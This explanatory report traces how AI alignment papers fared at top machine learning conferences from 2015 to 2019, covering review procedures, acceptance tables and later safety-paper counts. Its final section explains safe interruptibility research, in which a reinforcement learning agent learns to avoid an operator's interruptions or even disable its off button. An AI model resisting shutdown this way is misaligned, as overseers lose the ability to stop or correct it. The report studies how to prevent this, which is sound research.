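# Acceptance of AI alignment papers at top machine learning venues, 2015 to 2019

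## What did a top conference ask of a paper?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and remain open to correction. It developed at the margins of machine learning, the study of programs that improve through data or experience. Between 2015 and 2019, a small number of alignment papers passed peer review at the leading conferences in machine learning and artificial intelligence. Much of the other work that shaped the field appeared in workshops, on blogs, or as preprints, which are papers posted publicly without review, usually on arXiv. This may be because reviewers wanted theorems or high scores on standard tasks, and early alignment work often had neither. It may also be that researchers never submitted the work. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the conferences required and how much of their decision-making an outsider can see.

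### Alignment research in 2015

In 2015 perhaps a few dozen people worked on alignment full time. They worried that a machine very good at pursuing a goal could do great harm if the goal was slightly wrong, and might resist attempts to change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had brought this argument to a wide audience a year earlier in *Superintelligence*. Some researchers turned it into mathematical questions about idealised agents, such as how a perfectly rational agent should reason about itself, or whether it would let its operators switch it off. Others started from existing learning algorithms and asked how a machine could find out what people want by watching what they do.

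The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mostly the first kind of work. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mixed philosophy with some computer science. The most important university groups for this history were Stuart Russell's at the University of California, Berkeley, which became the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and Marcus Hutter's at the Australian National University. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded in December 2015, built safety teams over the following years. Conferences mattered more to some of these groups than to others, since a doctoral student at Berkeley needed conference papers to get a job and a researcher at a nonprofit funded by donations did not.

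Much of the work uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (a program that acts) by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner writes a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number for each situation or action, such as one point for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot tries different actions, repeats those that earn points, and settles on a way of behaving, called a policy, that makes the expected total as large as possible. This total is written E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R is the reward function, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points worth a little less. Because the reward depends on dust picked up and not on whether the floor is clean, a robot that empties its bag onto the carpet and sucks the dust up again will score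 very well.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. For example, a robot that watches its owner clean the flat and always steer around the cat's bowl could infer that the bowl probably matters. But behaviour alone can't identify the right reward function, because many fit the same behaviour. Even one that gives zero for everything fits, since it makes any way of cleaning as good as any other. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about how people choose and how often they make mistakes.

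### Why conferences, and which ones

Machine learning, like much of computer science, publishes mainly through annual conferences, while most sciences publish mainly in journals. Conferences are preferred mainly because they are faster, deciding within months when a journal can take a year or more. A main-track paper is a full paper accepted through a conference's central review. It counts as a finished publication and weighs heavily in hiring. Conferences also host workshops, one-day side meetings that review shorter or provisional papers lightly and usually leave them out of the proceedings. Workshop papers reach an audience but bring much less credit than main-track papers.

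The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018) is the largest machine learning conference. Its nearest rival, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also favours new algorithms, theory about them, and experiments comparing them. ICML was much smaller. MIT's *Conference statistics* lists 1,327 submissions to ICML in 2016 against 2,406 to NeurIPS, and Naver Labs Europe's *The Thirty-second Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2018) puts the ratio that year at roughly one to two. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) covers all of AI, including logic, planning and multi-agent systems, so a paper there need not contain a learning algorithm. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) accepted only around a hundred papers a year. It specialises in probability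 and decision-making, which makes it well suited to theory. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a younger conference devoted mostly to neural networks, matters here chiefly for its open reviewing.

NeurIPS grew very fast in these years.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 21.9% | 3,852 |
| 2016 | 2,406 | 568 | 23.6% | 5,231 |
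| 2017 | 3,240 | 679 | 21.0% | 8,008 |
| 2018 | 4,854 | 1,010 | 20.8% | 8,648 |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,428 | 21.6% | 13,000 |

The paper counts for 2016, 2017 and 2019 come from the program chairs, the researchers who run the selection. They appear in *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016), NIPS's *opening remarks* (2017) and *What we learned from NeurIPS 2019 data* (NeurIPS, 2019). The 2015 row comes from the MIT page, and ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2015* has the same number of accepted papers. The 2018 row comes from the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *neurips 2018 conference review* (2018). Attendance is from a NeurIPS fact sheet (2020). The 2019 chairs based their acceptance rate on the 6,614 papers still under consideration when decisions went out.

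Submissions more than tripled while the acceptance rate barely changed. Conferences rejected nearly four in five papers, whatever the subject, and the outcome depended partly on luck, so the rejection of one alignment paper is very weak evidence of how reviewers regarded alignment.

### One review cycle

The calendar in NeurIPS's *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018) lists the steps toward a decision. Authors had to upload their papers by 18 May, with names and affiliations removed and at most eight pages, not counting references. They could put proofs, data and code in a supplement, which reviewers did not have to read. Reviewers then bid for the papers they wanted, and the Toronto Paper Matching System, a software tool, helped the program chairs match submissions to suitable reviewers. Each paper also had an area chair, a researcher in charge of about 20 submissions. Reviewers and area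 chairs did not know the authors' names, but the senior area chairs above them did.

Each reviewer had three weeks from 21 June to review four to six papers. In the last week of July, authors read the reviews and replied to correct misunderstandings or answer questions. The area chair then led two weeks of discussion among the reviewers, agreed on an initial decision with the senior area chair, and wrote a meta-review explaining it. The program chairs rarely overruled unanimous reviewers. Authors heard the decision on 5 September, three months before the conference. Most accepted papers were presented as posters. Of the 679 papers that NIPS accepted in 2017, 527 were posters and 40 were full talks.

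In 2016 each paper had almost six reviewers on average. Von Luxburg and colleagues assigned each submission three invited reviewers and three volunteers from the conference's own authors, and about 1,200 of the roughly 1,850 volunteers were doctoral students. The 2017 chairs dropped the volunteers and promised at least three reviews per paper, and the average in 2019 was about three. NeurIPS found that about 20% of initial scores changed during the discussion stage in 2019, so around half of all submissions had at least one score change.

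Under this system, it was hard to find reviewers who knew a new subject. The 62 subject areas in 2016 included reinforcement learning, game theory, and privacy and security, but none was called safety or alignment. The matching software compared submissions with reviewers' earlier publications, and few reviewers could have published on alignment by then. An alignment paper's reviewer was therefore likely to be a specialist in whichever technical field the paper borrowed from. Older subjects had a milder form of the same problem. In 2019, fewer than a third of all submissions had a reviewer whose work they cited.

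Newcomers also did worse. In 2019 the chairs looked at submissions with no author who had been invited onto the program committee. These made up close to 30% of the total, and only about one in ten was accepted, although reviewers had bid for them as eagerly as for any others. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether these papers were weaker or were good but written by people who did not know the expected form, but some alignment authors were in that position.

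Alignment researchers could post a paper on arXiv before submitting it to NeurIPS without hurting its chances. NeurIPS's *Author Guidelines* (2017) allowed preprints and asked reviewers not to search for them. That year NeurIPS accepted 29% of the papers already online and 15% of the rest. In 2019 it accepted 34% of papers that at least one reviewer had seen online. The 2019 chairs suggested that authors may post their better papers or that reviewers may be kinder to well-known names, but they could not tell which explanation was right.

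### The criteria

In 2016 reviewers gave each paper four scores from 1 to 5, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity. A 3 meant good enough for a poster. There was no overall score, because the chairs wanted area chairs to weigh the arguments instead of averaging numbers. By 2018 the conference had returned to a single overall score from 1 to 10, and reviewers rated their confidence separately. A 6 meant marginally above the threshold and a 5 marginally below. A reviewer who gave a 10 was declaring that they would consider never reviewing for the conference again if it rejected the paper.

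The written part of the review covered four criteria, and the wording was the same in 2018 and in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2019):

- **Quality.** Is the paper technically sound, and are its claims "well supported by theoretical analysis or experimental results"? Is it complete, or still work in progress?
- **Clarity.** Is it well organised, and could an expert reproduce the results from it?
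- **Originality.** Are the tasks or methods new, or a new combination of known techniques? Does it cite related work adequately?
- **Significance.** Will others use or build on the ideas? Does it advance the state of the art, or offer unique data, conclusions or approaches?

A benchmark is a shared task with a score, such as a set of Atari games, that researchers use to compare methods. A state-of-the-art result is the best score yet reported on a benchmark. The criteria did not require such a result. For quality, either theory or experiment was enough. For significance, the state of the art was one question among several, and NeurIPS told reviewers to prefer solid technical papers that "explore new territory" to those that improved on the best score only incrementally. In 2019 the chairs went further and listed kinds of contribution that deserved publication, including papers connecting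 separate fields and critical analyses arguing that the community was pursuing the wrong outcome. These descriptions fit much alignment research well.

The examples that came with the criteria were less generous. On the 2019 review form, NeurIPS asked what authors would have to do to earn a higher score. Its suggested answers were to add comparisons with other methods, find another dataset, relax the assumptions of a theorem, explain the difference from earlier work, or write more clearly. The first three apply only to papers built around an experiment or a proof. In both years the chairs reprinted part of a real review of a paper on safe reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field that studies how agents can avoid dangerous actions while they learn. The reviewer called the problem very important and short of good solutions, but complained that the theorems were hard to use in practice and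 that the experiments took place in "quite a simple toy domain". Alignment researchers constantly used toy domains, or toy environments, which are very small simulated worlds, often grids, built to show one effect.

One sample review is limited evidence of what reviewers wanted. The chairs reprinted it to show how to list strengths and weaknesses, and the paper was accepted. In another of their samples, the reviewer leaned towards rejecting a paper on protein docking, even though it modestly improved on the state of the art, because it applied a known technique in a fairly obvious way. Still, a first-time reviewer looking for a model of good practice would have seen toy experiments listed as a fault.

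The other conferences asked similar questions. ICML used a quality score and a confidence score in 2015, according to its *Reviewer Guidelines*. UAI (2015) had a seven-point scale and told reviewers who found experiments unrealistic to suggest remedies, such as larger or more realistic datasets. ICLR's organisers made the most explicit allowance for young subjects in their *Guidance for Reviewers* (2019), reminding reviewers that papers taking risks in less explored areas would probably have less polished results.

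### What outsiders can read today

Reviews of accepted NeurIPS papers are public, without the reviewers' names. NeurIPS (2013) was already telling reviewers to expect this, and in its 2017 guidelines it promised to publish the meta-reviews too. The meta-reviews can be very short. One posted by NeurIPS (2019) takes two sentences to report that the reviewers were positive but unsure of themselves at first, that the authors' reply answered a few questions, and that everyone then agreed to accept the paper. The posted reviews generally leave out the overall scores. The chairs asked reviewers to update their reviews after the authors replied, so readers often see a revised opinion instead of the original, which would have been more revealing.

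NeurIPS did not post the reviews of papers it rejected. Over the five years it received about 19,000 submissions and accepted about 4,100, leaving some 15,000 rejections with no public explanation. Papers resubmitted in a later year are counted more than once. In 2016 the program chairs set up an online exhibition of rejected papers, reasoning that some "hidden gems" must be among them, but only authors who volunteered took part. When a reviewer of an accepted alignment paper complains about toy experiments, the complaint evidently did not prevent acceptance, but the public reviews don't show how many other papers were rejected because of the same complaint.

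Since its 2017 meeting, ICLR has run its main reviewing on a public website, OpenReview, where the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers stay up. ICML and IJCAI sent reviews to authors but kept them private in these years, and UAI appears to have done the same. For alignment papers at those three conferences, the evidence is the paper itself and anything its authors have said about how it was accepted.

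## Which alignment papers did the top venues accept?

NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI and UAI accepted about nineteen alignment papers between 2015 and 2019. This count includes papers whose authors stated an alignment motive or are known to have had one, and excludes workshop papers.

Eleven of the nineteen papers appear in *Research*, a list of everything that Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and its affiliates at other universities have published since 2016. Krakovna (2016) recommended two more, both from UAI in 2016, in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Another paper, *AGI Safety Literature Review* by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, is a survey of the field for IJCAI in 2018. The other five came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford, the Australian National University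 (ANU) and EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

| Year | Venue | Paper | Institutions | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | None | – | – |
| 2016 | NeurIPS | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | UC Berkeley | New formal model |
| 2016 | UAI | Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind, Oxford | Theorem |
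| 2016 | UAI | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | ANU, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Theorem |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Inverse Reward Design* | UC Berkeley | New formal model |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Amin, Jiang and Singh, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Google, Michigan | Theorem |
| 2017 | NeurIPS | Christiano and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI, DeepMind | Benchmark experiment |
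| 2017 | NeurIPS | El Mhamdi and colleagues, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | EPFL | Theorem |
| 2017 | IJCAI | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | UC Berkeley | New formal model |
| 2017 | IJCAI | Milli and colleagues, *Should Robots be Obedient?* | UC Berkeley | New formal model |
| 2017 | IJCAI | Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* | ANU, DeepMind | New formal model |
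| 2018 | NeurIPS | Armstrong and Mindermann, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* | Oxford, Toronto | Theorem |
| 2018 | NeurIPS | Ibarz and colleagues, *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* | DeepMind, OpenAI | Benchmark experiment |
| 2018 | NeurIPS | Desai, Critch and Russell, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* | UC Berkeley | Theorem |
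| 2018 | ICML | Malik and colleagues, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | UC Berkeley | New algorithm |
| 2018 | IJCAI | Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* | Michigan | New algorithm |
| 2018 | IJCAI | Everitt and colleagues, *AGI Safety Literature Review* | ANU | Survey |
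| 2019 | NeurIPS | Carroll and colleagues, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* | UC Berkeley, Princeton | Experiment in a new game environment |
| 2019 | ICML | Shah and colleagues, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* | UC Berkeley | Experiment in a toy environment |
| 2019 | UAI | Milli and Dragan, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* | UC Berkeley | Theorem, with data from people |

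The table includes nine of the 4,088 papers NeurIPS accepted over the five years, or about one in 450. It also includes five papers from IJCAI, three from UAI and two from ICML. UAI was much smaller than NeurIPS, so three papers there is a respectable number for a subject with so few researchers.

Berkeley researchers wrote nine of the nineteen papers, and DeepMind researchers contributed to four. Only the EPFL paper came from a group with no link to CHAI or to the other organisations already working on alignment. An alignment paper submitted in these years was therefore quite likely to come from one of about half a dozen research groups, though the conferences hid the names from reviewers.

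Twelve of the papers mainly offered a theorem or a new formal model. Only two ran their main experiments on standard benchmarks, and both were collaborations between OpenAI and DeepMind. So an alignment paper did not need a state-of-the-art result to be accepted. Mathematical papers seem to have been more common among those accepted, but this may only reflect what alignment researchers preferred to write. Success rates cannot be compared without the rejected papers.

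In 2018, IJCAI published the survey by Everitt and colleagues in a separate track for surveys, so it did not have to compete with papers reporting new results. The survey is a guide to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Everitt and colleagues sorted the known problems into groups, such as giving a system the right goals, getting it to cooperate when its designers try to fix it, and keeping it from fatal mistakes while it learns. The survey contains no theorems or experiments. They opened it by arguing that uncontrolled AGI could be catastrophic, which evidently did not disqualify a paper at IJCAI that year.

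### Borderline cases

CHAI's list needs some care. It dates several 2022 papers to later NeurIPS conferences, up to 2027, possibly because of a spreadsheet autofill error. It also includes a lot of ordinary AI research, because many of CHAI's affiliates also worked on other topics. One NeurIPS 2018 paper is listed under value alignment, although it is about giving an agent extra internal rewards to raise its score on the original task. An ICML 2019 paper by Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues is about predicting which gambles people will choose. Like most psychology research, it could eventually help a machine understand its users, but that is only a loose connection to alignment.

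Three exclusions are closer calls. At NeurIPS 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine inferred what people wrongly believe about how a system works, so that a machine could tell a mistaken action from an intended one. At ICML 2019, Xu and colleagues sped up inverse reinforcement learning by reusing what a program had learned about people's goals in earlier tasks. At NeurIPS 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause presented an algorithm that explores an unknown environment without getting into situations it can't reverse. Krakovna counted this last paper as relevant to long-term safety. A looser standard would include all three, bringing the total to twenty-two.

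Workshop papers can also be mistaken for main-track papers. In May 2019 CHAI (2019) announced that ICML had accepted two of its papers and then described three. The third, by Carroll and colleagues, had also been submitted to NeurIPS. After the conference, CHAI (2019) reported that Shah and colleagues had given a five-minute talk and a poster in the main programme, while Carroll and colleagues had shown a poster at a workshop. NeurIPS accepted the Carroll paper for its main track that autumn, so a count based on the May announcement would have listed it under the wrong conference.

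The table probably also misses some papers. CHAI keeps a list of its members' publications, but professors elsewhere with the same concerns had no reason to keep one. The true number for the four conferences could easily be thirty, which would still be under one per cent of the papers they accepted.

### Where the rest of Berkeley's work appeared

Most of CHAI's own alignment work went elsewhere. Its list has 31 items from 2016 to 2019 under the heading "Value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning", which is the nearest thing to a complete record for any one group. They divide up as follows:

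| Where the work appeared | Items |
|---|---|
| Robotics conferences and journals | 9 |
| NeurIPS, ICML and UAI main tracks | 8 |
| Workshops | 6 |
| Preprint only | 4 |
| ICLR | 2 |
| Other (AI ethics, cognitive science) | 2 |

Two of the eight main-track papers here, on internal rewards and on transferring goals between tasks, are not in the register. Five of the register's papers are missing here because CHAI filed them under other headings, such as human-robot cooperation.

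Surprisingly, some of the papers appeared at robotics venues. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's leading researchers, ran a robotics laboratory, and a conference on human-robot interaction was a natural place for her students to publish a paper about a robot working out what a person wants. Such papers are little evidence of how machine learning reviewers saw alignment, since those reviewers may never have received them. Only four of the 31 items were preprints without a venue when CHAI drew up the list, so this group, at least, got most of its papers past some kind of reviewer.

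### What participants noticed

An observer looking for alignment papers at NeurIPS 2015 would have found none. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, highlighted work on robots, image generation, faster training and networks with memory. The closest candidate at the four conferences that year was a UAI paper by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter on the computability of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent. Alignment researchers at ANU built on this theory, but the paper is about how hard it is to compute what such an agent would do, not whether its goals are the right ones.

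Long-term safety came up that year at a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, which Krakovna helped to organise. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had earlier compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri, but he still thought somebody should work on the problem. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, listed research topics that included keeping an agent's goals stable, making it interruptible, containing it, and formalising thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*. The next summer, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford had a paper on interruptibility at UAI.

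By the end of 2016, Krakovna could list six NeurIPS papers relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main track, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and a paper on exploring without irreversible mistakes, and four were at workshops. She was pleased with the number, but most of the work concerned inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for more variety the next year. The 2017 papers at NeurIPS and IJCAI were somewhat more varied. They also covered interruption, learning from people's comparisons, and agents whose reward signal is wrong, the subject of a paper Krakovna co-wrote.

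David Abel, a reinforcement learning researcher, had a similar impression of the 2017 conference. In *NeurIPS 2017*, Abel (2017) wrote that safety research seemed to be "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community", and he welcomed it. He thought that people across machine learning had long cared about some of the same problems, but had approached them with different motives, methods and vocabulary. He named no papers to support his impression, but 2017 has the most acceptances of any year in the table, with seven, up from three in 2016.

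The mixing did not lead to steady growth in acceptances. The table has six papers for 2018 and three for 2019. At NeurIPS the number fell from four to one while the conference's accepted papers more than doubled. These changes are weak evidence of a trend, since two or three different decisions would have reversed or removed it, and in 2019 ICLR accepted another Berkeley paper, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that would have counted if one of the other conferences had accepted it. Still, the counts don't show alignment growing as fast as machine learning did.

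Abel also wanted researchers in his own field, reinforcement learning, to go beyond asking which algorithm collected the most reward on a task. He wanted them to study how well an algorithm had explored, how often it found a really bad policy, and why it failed. Alignment researchers with toy environments wanted to ask similar questions. At least some people in the reviewing pool were open to papers without a top score.

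### A language model counts the papers

Nobody systematically counted safety papers at the time. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports a later attempt to count them among all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 on. It doesn't cover 2015 to 2018, and it leaves out IJCAI and UAI.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first reads each paper's title and abstract and classifies the paper as AI safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale. Finally, a program searches the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organisations and funders, and a language model checks whether each match is an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

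By this count, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019 were about safety, or 0.3%. The number rose to 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026 it was 999 out of 11,979, or 8.3%, not including NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The conferences accepted over four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but safety's share also grew about 25-fold.

Only three of the table's 2019 papers were at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR, including *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* at ICLR. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a total of nine for 2019 without naming the papers, so the table must leave out or miss at least six of them. Most of these are probably about subjects that the classifier counts as safety but a narrow definition of alignment excludes. Five of the nine had links to a safety organisation or funder, so the other four probably came from researchers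 outside the alignment community.

The subfields show how wide the category is. These are the totals for 2019 to 2026:

| Subfield | Papers | Subfield | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
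| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, makes up 28% of the total. Adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep systems working when somebody tampers with their inputs, was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, did much to start alignment research but has almost no presence in the conference boom that followed. It has 27 papers in eight years, including one of the only three in the register for 2016.

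The count of nine is approximate. The project acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and with so few papers, reclassifying one would change the 2019 total by a ninth. The project also read only abstracts, which is a problem for early work because authors had less reason in 2019 than in 2026 to put the word "safety" in an abstract. The abstract of the Carroll paper, for example, describes agents that coordinate badly with people in a cooking game and never mentions safety or alignment, so a classifier could reasonably file it under general capabilities. Some of the growth may therefore be a change in wording, but this is unlikely to explain more than a small part of a 25-fold increase.

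The classifier covers only accepted papers, which is the most important limitation and one the project acknowledges. The 0.3% could mean that conferences rejected safety papers or that hardly anyone submitted them.

### How much alignment research was there?

A database by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel helps with this second possibility, because it covers research whether or not a conference accepted it. They built it as a side project, mainly to help donors compare organisations working on the safety of transformative AI (AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did). They asked 17 organisations, including CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for lists of their work, and added papers from the references of review articles. Work did not have to be peer reviewed, so preprints, reports and theses count if they address other researchers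 and have a conventional academic format.

For 2019, Riedel and Deibel list 73 technical papers from the safety organisations, and 92 when they include everyone else they found. The four conferences accepted three papers from that year that meet the narrower definition of alignment, or about one for every thirty in the database. This ratio is not an acceptance rate, because many of the 92 appeared in other conferences and journals, some were never meant for a conference, and a paper could take a year or more to get from preprint to proceedings. The two definitions also don't match exactly. Still, the comparison shows that alignment researchers were writing many papers by 2019, and that very few of them ended up in the main tracks of these four conferences.

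The larger total is also less reliable than it looks, because Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of the safety organisations and found outside papers haphazardly. They also dated each preprint by its first appearance and moved it to a later year if it was published then, so the count for any one year can later shrink. They could not explain the fall from 73 papers in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

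### Do robustness papers count?

The database soon led to an argument about what belongs in it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that it included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar pictures, but left out an earlier Hendrycks benchmark on much the same problem that had four times as many citations. As far as Steinhardt could see, the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this bias would hurt junior doctoral students most. He also wanted to add work from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon on verification, which gives mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer.

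Riedel agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, but doubted that the robustness papers belonged in it. Riedel and Deibel wanted research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and left out papers that people would probably have written anyway. Hendrycks's papers were doubtful by this test, as were many of DeepMind's robustness papers, which Riedel was also willing to drop. Riedel did not insist that authors mention transformative AI, because their colleagues at some institutions would have found such a mention too strange.

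Steinhardt replied that if a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on verification and academia had ignored them, their papers would surely have gone into the database. Instead, he said, verification caught on because a couple of early papers showed that it could be done, and now it looked too mainstream to count. This rule excludes a safety topic once it succeeds. Riedel accepted that the hypothetical papers should not have gone in either. He added that he and Deibel lacked the expertise to judge which papers had really mattered for safety, and that there were far too many merely relevant papers to include them all.

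Steinhardt's argument seems right about the history of ideas. Judging motive also tends to mean judging reputation, since outsiders more readily trust the motives of someone at a known safety organisation. The table above has the same weakness. Researchers can also stop writing about motives they still have. Everitt and colleagues noted that, over successive agendas, researchers had translated grand questions about AGI into concrete machine learning problems, until in one Berkeley agenda the connection to AGI "has all but vanished".

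Other people who tried to define the field had to make the same choice. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI research for policymakers, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own, had staff label articles with it, and trained a classifier on the labels (*How we define AI safety tools*). In *What are good alignment conference papers*, adamShimi (2021) asked for examples from the top conferences and deliberately left "alignment" undefined to see what people would suggest. Only Hendrycks answered directly. He listed fourteen of his own papers and put one under alignment. The others were about robustness, spotting unusual inputs, and measuring what models can do. He had chosen these subjects partly because reinforcement learning, the subject of most papers in the table, was a small part of machine learning, and because he expected work in grids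 and simulated robots to age badly.

A few papers of this kind are enough to change the totals. Two papers on Hendrycks's list appeared at ICML and NeurIPS in 2019, and one of the verification papers Steinhardt wanted was at ICML the same year. Adding these three would raise the 2019 count from three to six, and a serious search for robustness papers would find many more.

The narrow definition is better for studying how reviewers treated alignment. A robustness paper could go to reviewers who already worked on robustness and could compare scores on a standard dataset. They did not have to be persuaded that machines might one day resist being switched off, so the acceptance of a robustness paper is weak evidence about the chances of a paper that depended on that claim.

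## What did reviewers want from theorem papers?

Alignment researchers used proofs to publish ideas that no benchmark could test. Five of the accepted papers rely mainly on proofs. Two are about agents that an operator can interrupt, and three are about inferring the right goal from evidence that may be misleading. In all five, the researchers defined a problem in standard reinforcement learning terms, proved something about it, and connected it to earlier papers that a specialist would know. That seems to have been most of what reviewers required, judging by the three papers whose reviews NeurIPS has published.

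### Interrupting one robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for 0.6 points a step, or go outside and carry boxes in, for 1 point, because that job matters more. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets 0 points instead of 1. Carrying boxes is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, even without counting the walk outside, which earns nothing. Sorting is worth more, so the robot learns to stay inside. The reward function was right, but the operator's interruptions have become part of the task, which nobody intended. In a worse case, the robot would learn to disable the off button.

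An agent is safely interruptible if an operator can stop it again and again without teaching it to avoid or seek these interruptions. To make this exact, Orseau and Armstrong moved the interruption out of the world and into the agent. They treated it as a short period in which a different policy takes over, as if the robot walked back inside by itself and nobody had to carry it. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

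- The initiation function I has the value 1 when the agent should stop what it is doing, for example because the operator has pressed a button or the robot is close to a cliff.
- The interruption policy is what the agent does instead, such as standing still or stepping back.
- The number θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys at step t.

At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ × I, and its own policy π the rest of the time. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θₜ rising to 1 under which π ends up as good as the best possible policy. The comparison starts from the situations the interrupted agent has reached and assumes that no more interruptions will follow. The agent should therefore learn to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

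θₜ cannot simply be 1 from the start, because a robot that always turns back at the door never finds out what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong proved that θₜ = 1 − c/log t leaves enough room for exploration, where c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is a lot for an emergency button. They left open whether obedience could rise faster.

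They then examined two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. After each step, both move the number a little towards a new estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

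Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next situation, and α sets the size of the change. In Q-learning, the maximum is taken over all possible next actions a′, while in Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

This small difference determines whether forced walks back indoors change the robot's entry for going outside. Under Q-learning, that entry depends on the best action available outside, which is carrying a box. The zero for a forced walk goes into the entry for walking back, so the entry for going outside doesn't change. Under Sarsa, the entry for going outside is an average over what the robot actually does next. On rainy days it walks back, so the entry falls and the robot stays inside.

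Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any finite world where the agent can get from every situation to every other, provided that it keeps trying every action. They proved that Sarsa is not, using a world with only two situations. In the first, the agent can collect 0.9 points and stay, or collect 1 point and move to the second. There it can collect 1 point a step unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, collecting 1 point forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and collecting 0.9 forever is worth 1.8. But if the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, moving to the second situation is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in the first situation, where the operator can't interrupt it, and the value of its policy remains permanently 0.2 below that of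 the best uninterrupted policy.

An easy repair is to have Sarsa update its table with an action drawn from its own policy, rather than the action forced by an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that this modified Sarsa is safely interruptible too.

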